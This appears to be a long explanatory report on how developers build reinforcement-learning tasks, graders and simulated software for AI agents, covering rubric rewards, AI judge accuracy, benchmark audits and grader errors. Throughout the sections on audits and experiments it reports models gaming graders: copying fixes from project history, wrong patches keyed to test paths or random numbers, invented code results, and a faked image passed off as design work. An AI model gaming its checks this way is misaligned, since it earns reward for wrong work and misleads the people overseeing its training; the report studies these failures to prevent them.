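Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each s is the AI judge's score for it, from 0 to 1. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for naming likely causes and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises emergency care but names no causes and recommends an unsafe dose would earn 1 point. An ordinary answer check is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, so the same training method can use both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics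 for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) keeps subject-matter experts involved, but other projects have a model write the rubrics too.

### Turning web text into tasks

The simplest way to make tasks from web text is to have a model read a document and write a question with a short answer that a program can match, as the earlier system Webscale-RL does. *Golden Goose* (2026) instead hides a reasoning step in a passage and asks the model to choose the missing step from several options. This produced about 700,000 tasks, many of them from text without a checkable answer. The paper also compares two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained further on an existing pool of tasks and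 the other on that pool plus the new tasks. On some tests, scores fell with the old pool alone and rose when the new tasks were added.

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) turns web text into questions with rubrics. The software discards poor documents and assigns each of the rest a field and three kinds of reader, so a medical article might yield one question for a doctor and another for a family caregiver. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to the document and that the rubric covers the main points.

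This process produced 101,847 tasks from about 100 million tokens of text, or roughly one per thousand tokens. The software kept 71.6% of what it processed. The collection has more tasks than DeepSeek's agent pool, and most are in fields that have few answer checks, including 18,878 in social science and 13,974 in medicine. But the tasks are questions to answer in text, with no software to operate, so they can't replace a simulated accounting system.

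Li, Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these tasks and compared it with one trained on question-and-answer pairs with pass-or-fail rewards, following Webscale-RL:

| Test | Pass-or-fail rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 36.08 | 41.45 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 35.61 | 54.88 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 37.09 | 38.24 |
| Knowledge across subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 49.50 | 49.36 |
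| Average of all seven tests | 48.30 | 52.69 |

Most of the improvement is in following instructions, and there is none in knowledge. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of the medical gain may come from learning the style of answer that rubric graders favour. The results still show that a developer can get useful training tasks from ordinary documents, at least for a small model with little other training.

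### How accurate the AI judges are

These methods depend on the judge's accuracy. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) describes an AI judge for freelance projects. The judge opened the agent's work and a professional's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center adjusted the judge to match the 3.3% acceptance rate that human evaluators had given four earlier agents, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 8.33%.

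Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed should have failed. Training on those verdicts would mostly have rewarded unacceptable work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in design software, which AI agents are still weak at using.

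Although lenient, the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GRPO needs only relative scores, so leniency alone may not matter, but in training the judge would have to rank several attempts by one model at one project. That is harder than ranking whole models, where errors on individual projects partly cancel out.

More detailed rubrics may not solve the problem. Mazeika and colleagues tried a separate rubric for each project and found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. But the accuracy of automatic grading depends on the kind of work. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, the automatic grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

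### Simulators and laboratories

In laboratory science, the most trustworthy grader is an experiment. An automated laboratory could save labour, but it can't make cells grow faster. One that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need 25 days to grade the attempts in a single update the size of Xiaomi's, so for now laboratories are better suited to testing a few promising candidates than to grading every attempt. Developers can also ask a model to predict the results of past experiments, which makes grading fast but limits the supply of tasks to experiments with recorded results.

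Simulators meet the requirements for speed and resetting, and models are improving quickly in them. Anthropic lists scores of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test. A simulator with inaccurate friction or chemistry can still reward a method that fails in the real world, so developers have to check some results physically.

### The Remote Labor Index and the claim that capability follows gradability

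If Wei is right, agents should do worse on work that only people can grade well. The Remote Labor Index is one way to test this. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

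In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, while models were improving rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

The low starting point fits Wei's argument, but the details fit it less well. The early successes included logos and sound effects, whose quality is hard for a program to grade, while many of the failures were easy to detect. Files were corrupted in 17.6% of the agents' submissions, and 35.7% of submissions were incomplete, such as a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Developers could have trained models to avoid these faults without a grader for artistic quality.

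Some of the later improvement came from better equipment. For the July results, agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50 or $150. A second agent criticized the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center says this criticism improved results but doesn't say by how much.

Anthropic lists the scores of Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Fable 5.2 (41.3%) side by side, and equipment probably explains less of that rise. Better vision may have helped, since the score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between the same two models. Practice on code and computer use may also have carried over to design work. Anthropic may also have built graders for similar projects, in which case the rise would support Wei. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

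The 23.4-point rise between those two models was larger than their gains on two coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 (16.7 points) and FrontierSWE v2 (13.6). Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but if progress depended mainly on easy grading, one would expect the coding gains to be larger. Models may also be strong in mathematics and code because both subjects are common in pretraining text, and because AI developers understand them well and use them in their own research.

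A weaker version of Wei's claim fits the evidence better. Tasks that are easy to grade are cheap to build, so developers train models on them first, but models can also improve at work that is harder to grade. Easy grading also doesn't guarantee success. A program could compare a music transcription with the published score, yet in July the Center listed transcribing music among the quick jobs that agents still could not do.

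The index may also overstate how capable agents are at remote work as a whole, because it leaves out jobs that require working with other people, such as tutoring and project management. Agents look less capable in tests on one organization's everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models averaged 65% on the rubrics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

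## How people build tasks, and the faults that waste training

AI developers buy many of their tasks from companies that hire lawyers, engineers and other experts to write them. Brendan Foody, chief executive of one such company, Mercor, goes through the steps of making a legal task in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

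### One legal task, from old case to finished grader

The lawyer writes a scenario based on a project they worked on at a large firm. They also outline the case file, listing every message, email and document, with file sizes. AI models help write the contents, and Mercor loads the files into copies of Google's office applications. The next step is the instruction, which in Foody's example is to compare one company's maximum liability under an oil statute with another's. The model has to find the relevant facts in the file before it can apply the law.

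A task should be just beyond what the model does reliably. Foody likes tasks that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in 16 tries, which fits the pass-rate thresholds described earlier.

The expert also works out a reference solution and writes the grader, in this case a rubric. A good rubric has to allow for answers the expert would not have written. For a slide deck, Foody says, the expert needs to consider about ten different decks that might work and dozens of possible mistakes.

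A blind solve then checks whether the instruction and the grader agree. A second expert does the task from the instruction alone, and the grader scores the result. If a competent expert fails, the grader may be checking something the instruction never mentions, or the task may be impossible. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used blind solves to repair a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. Whenever an engineer corrected a faulty instruction, a second engineer wrote code from the new text, and the correction was kept only if that code passed the hidden tests.

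A blind solve can't reveal a grader that passes incorrect work, because the second expert is trying to submit correct work. To find that fault, the builder needs bad attempts. Mercor has the model make ten attempts, scores them all with the rubric, and has people and AI agents check whether the scores are fair. The attempts also give a rough pass rate. The builder then looks for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, fixes them, and looks again. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations", and Patel and AJ say that engineers often notice a bug in an environment only after the model has found it.

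### Why reviewers are harder to manage than experts are to find

Foody says writing the tasks takes more human work than filling the case files, because a model can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. He estimates it might get half of the criteria right. Foody's company sells expert labour, so he has reason to stress this, but he allows exceptions, such as mathematics, some coding and cybersecurity.

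Checking tasks also takes a lot of labour. Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours from 23 engineers to judge 200 coding tasks that AI auditors had flagged, or about two hours per task, even though the tasks already had a reference solution and a working grader. Foody says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. If a quarter of those tasks needed two hours of review each, the work would require about 160 full-time people.

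A researcher at a newer AI developer told Barber and Denain that it is hard to find people to oversee the process, to keep contractors motivated, and to make sure that they really verify the tasks and aren't "just using LLMs". A contractor who hands the job to a language model defeats its purpose, since the task is supposed to catch what models get wrong. A manager can quickly confirm that a contractor is a qualified lawyer, but may have to pay a second lawyer to find out whether the first checked a rubric carefully.

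Even careful reviewers miss many faulty tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 coding tasks taken from GitHub, and kept 500 as a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Less than two years later, OpenAI stopped using it, partly because many of the remaining hard tasks were faulty.

### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader passes wrong work | Tests of a new cache cover only its error cases, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Rewards bad solutions |
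| The grader rejects right work | Tests look for a function by a name that the instruction never gives | Discourages good solutions |
| The task is impossible or ambiguous | The instruction describes one bug, but the tests check fixes for three | Wastes attempts |
| The answer leaks | The project's saved history contains the fix | Rewards looking up the answer |
| The setting is unrealistic | The model works alone on a job that people do with colleagues | Teaches skills that may not carry over to real work |

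The first four faults are mismatches between the instruction, the grader and the reference solution, so an auditor can look for them by comparing the three. Identifying ambiguity still takes judgement. The audit rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as faulty if most competent developers would write solutions that its tests reject. An unrealistic setting is harder to detect, because a task can be consistent without resembling real work. Most people Foody asks say that 60% or 70% of their job involves dealing with others, but he estimates that about 1% of tests measure this.

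### What the audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the instructions didn't mention. A few other problems brought the share of faulty tasks to 59.4%.

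OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500. But developers select training tasks in much the same way, dropping those the model has mastered and keeping those it still fails. The model never masters a task that rejects right answers, so that task stays in the pool while sound tasks leave. The share of faulty tasks can therefore rise as the model improves, even if developers add no new faulty tasks.

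OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks among the benchmark's 731, while engineers found 249.

Benchmarks usually get more scrutiny than training tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 21,099 tasks from three open training collections and discarded 3,238 because the tests would not run or did not agree with the reference solution. An AI agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches for the remaining tasks and ran the real grader on them. On 5,351 tasks, a wrong patch earned full reward. Only 7,500 tasks passed every check, including 1,233 whose instructions the agent had to rewrite.

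Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked how many of the patches that graders had accepted were wrong. The patches came from SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working code, and from a second training set, R2E-Gym. Rajan ran accepted patches alongside the reference fixes, and an AI reviewer judged the differences. One wrong patch detected the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

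| Collection | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a strong model often failed | 59.4% faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | All 731 public tasks | 27.4% broken according to AI agents, 34.1% according to engineers |
| SWE-Bench Pro (Dan and colleagues) | All 731 public tasks | 66% repaired or removed |
| Three open training sets | 17,861 tasks with working tests | 30.0% reward a plausible wrong patch |
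| SWE-smith | 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference | 6.9% wrong |
| R2E-Gym | 485 accepted patches, selected in the same way | 5.4% wrong |

These percentages measure different things. The 66% includes 223 tasks whose only individual change was to the grading files, often so that the grader would run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. The 30% counts tasks on which a wrong patch could pass, while the 6.9% counts wrong patches that did pass. Even when a test is weak, ordinary attempts often don't produce a wrong patch that passes it. Rajan's estimate also depends on the reviewer, ranging from 6.4% to 10.5% across three reviews, all by AI models.

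Audits of tasks outside ordinary bug fixing are smaller. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 environments. One had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format.

### Why hard tasks need better graders

A grading error rate that does little harm on an easy task can ruin a hard one. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks and succeeds 2% of the time, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures. The grader then rewards 200 successes and 196 of the 9,800 failures, so nearly half of all rewards go to wrong work.

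In general, if p is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes, then:

share of rewards that go to wrong attempts = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

| True success rate | f = 0.2% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 2% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 9% | 49% | 83% |

A developer who wants wrong attempts to earn no more than a tenth of all rewards can accept a false-pass rate of 11% when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.23% when it succeeds 2% of the time. Rejecting correct work increases the share of rewards that wrong attempts earn. If the grader in the first example also rejected half of the 200 successes, that share would be about two thirds.

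The formula also shows how a useless task can look like a good one. If a task is impossible and its grader passes 2% of failures, the model's measured pass rate is 2%, which meets the threshold some builders set for a hard task, even though every attempt the grader passes is a failure. A blind solve or a close look at the passing attempts might expose the fault.

The calculation treats f as fixed. In training, it can rise, because each false pass makes the behaviour that earned it more likely.

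### Experiments with wrong rewards

Some experiments suggest that models can tolerate a lot of error in their rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and corrupted the rewards. (All three work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.) When they inverted the test results for whole groups of attempts, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the uncorrupted run at corruption rates up to 20%, and fell by about two points at 30%. The experiment used 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true losses could be larger.

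This kind of error is unusually harmless. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If that happens to 20% of groups at random, the other 80% outweigh them, and the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The experiment also drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, whereas a gap in a real test suite is there every time. Corrupting 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Replacing the tests with a small AI judge lowered it to 0.704.

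Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge earlier reports that models learn well even from entirely wrong answer keys. In the mathematics data behind one such report, they found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. A model trained only on the remaining wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate than one trained with a correct key. They also studied human mistakes in 600 tasks that ask for a database query. Of these, 372 had errors, and models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5–12% less accurate.

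Grader errors can do much more harm when the model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with specific faults planted in the grader. Random errors mostly slowed learning. So did rejecting right answers in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid that format. A grader that accepted near misses stopped progress early, since almost every attempt earned the reward after about 50 steps. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had rarely triggered that fault at the start, so measuring the grader's error rate before training would have missed the danger.

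According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), more computing power can help only if the grader passes a larger share of right attempts than of wrong ones. If it does, grading errors tend to slow learning, and longer training can make up much of the loss. Otherwise, more training brings stagnation or decline. The analysis assumes that grading errors don't depend on how the model writes its answer, an assumption that Egashira and colleagues drop.

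Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and similarly concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. They also describe an experiment in which weak tests for short programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most used mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on graders for long agent tasks.

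Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests on 4,889 coding tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the tasks twice, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. With the new tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the old tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%, although it seemed to be mastering the training tasks faster. Here, 150 extra steps of training did not make up for weaker tests, which is the kind of evidence needed to argue that good tasks are in short supply.

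The size of the benefit is less clear. In a separate run on R2E-Gym with its original tests, the same model rose from 47.4% to 62.0%, mainly because Liu and colleagues had fixed faults in the training software. The model reached 65.0% with their curated pool, but both trained versions scored 38.3% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Faulty tasks can evidently teach a small model a lot, though the false-pass calculation suggests that faults would do more harm in tasks the model rarely solves.

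### How often models hack rewards, and what repair takes

In coding tasks, reward hacking often means finding an existing answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models took fixes from a project's saved history and copied finished code from leftover folders. A model can also write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or interfere with the grader.

How often models hack tasks depends heavily on what they can reach. Liu and colleagues tested a model with access to the project's history and the internet, and it hacked the task in 19 of 60 attempts. When they closed off both, they found no hacks, and the number of solved tasks fell from 39 to 30. *ScienceIDE* (2026) found much less hacking in 5,314 attempts at scientific coding tasks, where an error in the settings had left the network open. Models fetched outside material in 21 attempts, and the grader counted 13 of those as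 solved.

A model may copy an answer that it could have worked out itself. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of those after they blocked the site. In training, the reward would have encouraged copying in all 351 cases.

Some repairs work for every task at once, such as blocking the network, deleting old history and grading the patch in a fresh copy of the environment. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such measures cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Other repairs have to be made task by task. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had an AI agent search each prepared environment for exploits, fixed what it found and ran the agent again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes AI judges that examine tasks with no successful attempts to determine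 whether the task is really difficult or has a broken environment or an unfair test.

Repairs can introduce new faults. Rajan had an AI model write new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Running each new test on the reference solution catches this mistake with little effort. It is harder to know when the repairs are finished. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, checked their environments every one to three days during a single training run and made 305 fixes in a collection of 147 environments. Rajan attacked SWE-Bench Pro after the 404-hour repair and still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks.

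The result also depends on which model looks for wrong patches that pass the tests. Using the same tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. A grader that is strict enough for one model may therefore need more work before a developer can use it to train the next.

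## Simulated copies of workplace software

To practise updating customer records, a model needs a customer database and the software that people use to edit it. Developers usually train agents for office work in **software clones**, simulated copies of real websites and applications.

### Why developers avoid live websites

*CUA-Gym*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Alibaba, the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere, is a collection of 32,112 tasks for agents that operate computers. A full training run had 1,000 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks, or about two million attempts in total. On live sites, many of those attempts would have placed orders, sent messages or changed somebody's records.

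Live sites also change between attempts. If a hotel sells its last room after an agent's third attempt at booking it, the fourth attempt will fail whatever the agent does, and comparing the two rewards would mislead training. Developers can reset a clone to the same state before every attempt. *WebArena* (2023), an early set of self-hosted websites, gives two further reasons to avoid live sites: CAPTCHAs, which are meant to block automated visitors, and unannounced changes to a site's setup. Logins and request limits also cause problems, and some site owners refuse agents altogether. Amazon blocks most agents, according to Barber and Denain.

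A clone also lets the grader read data that the screen doesn't show, such as which account a payment went to, and lets its builder create rare situations on demand. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) includes copies of 11 popular websites, and researchers can set the copy of Uber to find no driver.

### One attempt in a copy of Slack

Slack is a chat program that many companies use. *CUA-Gym* includes a copy of it, along with the outline of a grader that checks whether the agent has created a channel called "engineering" and posted a message there. An attempt at such a task goes like this:

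1. A setup program creates a random session number and sends the copy its starting data: users, channels, messages and settings. The copy saves these as the initial snapshot.
2. The program opens the copy in a browser. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot.
3. The agent replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The copy updates its stored data and the agent gets a new screenshot. It has up to 100 turns.
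4. When the agent declares that it has finished, the grader asks the copy for the initial data, the current data and a list of every field that differs.
5. The grader looks for the expected changes. A channel with the right name earns 0.25, a message in that channel earns another 0.25, and further checks account for the rest.
6. The system restores the machine to a clean state for the next attempt.

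The session number keeps attempts separate, so many agents can use one copy at the same time. The training runs used 2,000 virtual machines in parallel. The comparison skips fields such as the time an item was last viewed, because otherwise reading a message would count as a change.

Grading by comparing stored data lets the agent complete the task in any way. In the copy of Salesforce, which companies use to track customers, turning a sales lead into an opportunity involves about 25 form fields, and the grader checks their values regardless of the clicks used to enter them. But the final data may not show whether the agent carefully edited a record or deleted and recreated it. The graders printed in full in *CUA-Gym* add points for expected changes and deduct none for unexpected ones, so an agent can receive full reward after damaging something that no check covers.

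Documents are harder to check than database fields. In one longer task, the agent reads the results of a poll in Slack, makes five slides about them and exports the slides as a PDF. The grader gives a tenth of the score if the second slide contains "28" and "12", the numbers of customers and staff who voted, along with a word such as "voting". A slide that said voting ran from 12 to 28 April would pass this check without reporting how many people voted.

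Garg and colleagues use a stricter rule, giving a reward of 0 unless every stored value that their grader checks matches exactly. They use an AI judge only when the task is to find and report information. However, *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agent reliability, used the AI judge for all 112 REAL tasks because it was more accurate than the check of stored data. A grader with access to the database can still be wrong, because somebody has to anticipate every acceptable final state.

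### Screenshots, browser pages and tool calls

Clones of office software come in three main forms, according to Barber and Denain. In the first, the agent sees screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. This works with almost any program, but screenshots use a lot of the model's context. A 100-turn attempt in *CUA-Gym* can reach about 200,000 tokens, above the 144,000-token limit, so the training software replaces older screenshots with short placeholders.

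In the second form, the agent receives the structure of a web page as text, including the label of each button and field, and can click an element without working out its coordinates. This depends on the site having good labels, and REAL has a setting that hides some of them. Browser control can also let an agent bypass the site. REAL keeps its data in the browser, and its most permissive mode lets an agent run its own code in the page, so an agent could in principle write the expected result directly into storage.

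In the third form, the agent calls functions instead of using a screen. For example, it might call one that creates a channel with a given name. These calls often go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds a large set of such tools on top of the simulated software firm in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024). This kind of clone needs a database and working functions but no buttons or menus, which should make it cheaper to build. It can't prepare an agent for programs without such functions, and one founder told Barber and Denain that some business software has to be operated through the screen.

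### How a bad copy teaches bad habits

One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". (To "vibe code" is to have an AI model write a program without checking its work closely.) If a copy of an accounting program stores an invoice as soon as the agent fills in the last field, but the real program requires a click on "Save", the agent learns to skip the click. It earns full reward in the copy and then loses its work in the real program. The developer may not notice, because scores in the copy keep rising.

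A faithful copy must therefore behave like the original as well as look like it. In *CUA-Gym*'s copy of Jira, a program for tracking projects, an issue can only move through the permitted sequence of statuses, and its sprint (a short period of planned work) must belong to the same project. The data matters too. Xu and colleagues filled their simulated company with data from real software projects and added more by hand, based on their own experience of the jobs.

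Real software is also slow and sometimes breaks. Researchers can add delays and errors to the sites Garg and colleagues built, but the *CUA-Gym* copies leave out delays, logins, request limits, connections to other services and rare server failures. The *CUA-Gym* copy of Slack has no notifications and doesn't show who is online.

A copy that always responds promptly could encourage an agent to act without checking the screen. During training, the *CUA-Gym* models learned to send several actions in one turn without a new screenshot between them, which made attempts 33–45% shorter at the same level of success. On a slow website, the second action might arrive before the page had loaded. The habit seems fairly safe here because the larger model mostly combined predictable steps, such as typing text and pressing a key. About 91% of its ordinary clicks were the only action in their turn.

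### How CUA-Gym generates copies, tasks and graders

AI agents wrote all 94 web applications in *CUA-Gym*. The developers used a US government database of occupations and Anthropic's Economic Index to estimate how often people use each type of software, and chose which products to copy based on those estimates. A planning agent researched each product, collected screenshots and wrote a specification. A second agent wrote the program. A third opened it in a browser, tried every interactive element and reported faults for the second to fix. The agents repeated this until no serious faults remained. If they ran out of rounds first, the developers held the copy back for manual review. The copies are small, with a median of 5,663 lines of code and 14 page types. The collection also includes 16 desktop applications in their original form, such as the LibreOffice spreadsheet.

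For each task, one agent writes two programs. The first creates the starting state, and the second creates the state that a correct attempt should produce. Another agent writes the grader. This agent can inspect both states but not the programs that made them, because seeing the programs might lead it to check for the same steps instead of the right result. The grader must give the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. An automatic scan rejects graders that use common shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. If the two agents can't make the task consistent in five rounds, the system drops the task.

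These checks cover only two states, while real attempts end in many others, so the developers filtered the tasks twice more. First, a panel of AI models voted on each task's clarity, difficulty and risk of reward hacking, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, and a program and an AI judge scored the attempts. If the two scores differed widely, the grader was sent back for revision. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks. Together, the two filters removed about 12% of the tasks that reached them.

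The last filter also limits how hard the tasks can be, because it removes any task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves. A much stronger model would probably already solve many of the remaining tasks nearly every time.

### What training in the copies achieved

*CUA-Gym* trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks. The models first imitated 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then went through reinforcement learning. At the stated settings, the reinforcement learning would have used each task about 12 times.

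| Test | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |
| WebArena (websites not used in training) | 40.8% → 44.5% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The larger model nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Imitation alone doesn't explain the smaller model's improvement, because its score after the imitation stage was about 53%, slightly below its starting score.

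The desktop results are weaker evidence about clones than they seem, because OSWorld-Verified includes LibreOffice and the code editor VS Code, and the models had practised on the real versions of both. The smaller model's largest gains were on the LibreOffice spreadsheet, VS Code and tasks that combine several applications. WebArena is a better test of the copied websites, but the gains on it were only 3.7 and 2.0 percentage points. The largest runs were not repeated, so part of these small gains could be chance. Neither test includes Slack, so the results don't show how well practice in a copy of Slack carries over to the real product.

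The developers also tried to separate the variety of environments from the amount of data. One reinforcement learning run on the smaller model took 192 processors and about five days, so they used supervised fine-tuning for this test. The model imitated successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions:

| Environments | Example attempts | Result on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | Lowest |
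| 80 | 3,000 | Modest improvement |
| 80 | 6,000 | Substantially larger further improvement |

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that going from 10 to 80 environments brings gains that more data alone can't. To show that, the developers would have needed a fourth condition, with 6,000 attempts from 10 environments. The test suggests that when a model learns by imitation, adding environments helps a little and adding attempts helps more. This may not hold for reinforcement learning.

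### Earlier simulations built by hand

Earlier collections have far fewer tasks, partly because people did much of the work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a newer test of web agents, comes between the two in size.

| Collection | Software | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (Garg and colleagues) | 11 copied websites | 112 |
| TheAgentCompany (Xu and colleagues) | Four open-source workplace services | 175 |
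| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | 10 simulated websites | 1,800 |
| *CUA-Gym* | 94 copied web applications and 16 real desktop ones | 32,112 |

Xu and colleagues used open-source alternatives, such as RocketChat in place of Slack and ownCloud in place of Google Drive, instead of writing imitations. These are finished products, so they should have fewer bugs than a quick copy, but an agent trained on them learns RocketChat's menus rather than Slack's. The simulated company also has coworkers, played by an AI model, who hold information missing from the instructions. The agent has to work out whom to ask, which few other tests require.

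Tasks in TheAgentCompany have checkpoints worth points. Half of the score is proportional to the points earned, and the other half is awarded only for completing the whole task. An agent that earns eight of ten points scores 0.4, while one that earns all ten scores 1. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. That model dates from 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

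In the original REAL paper, the best model, the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of the tasks. People given three minutes per task completed 96.42%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page lists later results, including 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.8% for GPT-5. But it lists the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, at 71.8% and 41.07%, so these scores can't all come from the same test conditions. The page covers 233 tasks, about twice the original number, and the software around the model may also have changed. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025), for example, giving agents a memory of earlier procedures raised the average REAL score from 40.3% to 44.1%.

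AGI, Inc., the company behind REAL, reports a much higher figure for its own agent on a narrower test. According to its *What is REAL Bench?*, the agent succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 shopping tasks in one of the copies. The agent probably has little left to learn from ordinary purchases there.

### What a copy costs

Simple copies are cheap by the standards of AI development. Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the usual price at about $20,000 per website in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Sellers hire overseas programmers to reproduce sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks in a browser. At that price, three hundred copies would cost about $6 million, and the buyer can reuse them for later models.

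Copies of complex products cost more. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of something like Slack costs around $300,000. A blogger who writes as andersonbcdefg claims, without giving a source, that leading developers regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of Salesforce and the project tracker Linear.

The tasks may cost more than the copy itself. Interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, so 300 tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000. A developer that already owns a good copy can keep adding tasks to it, but each new task still needs a sound instruction and grader.

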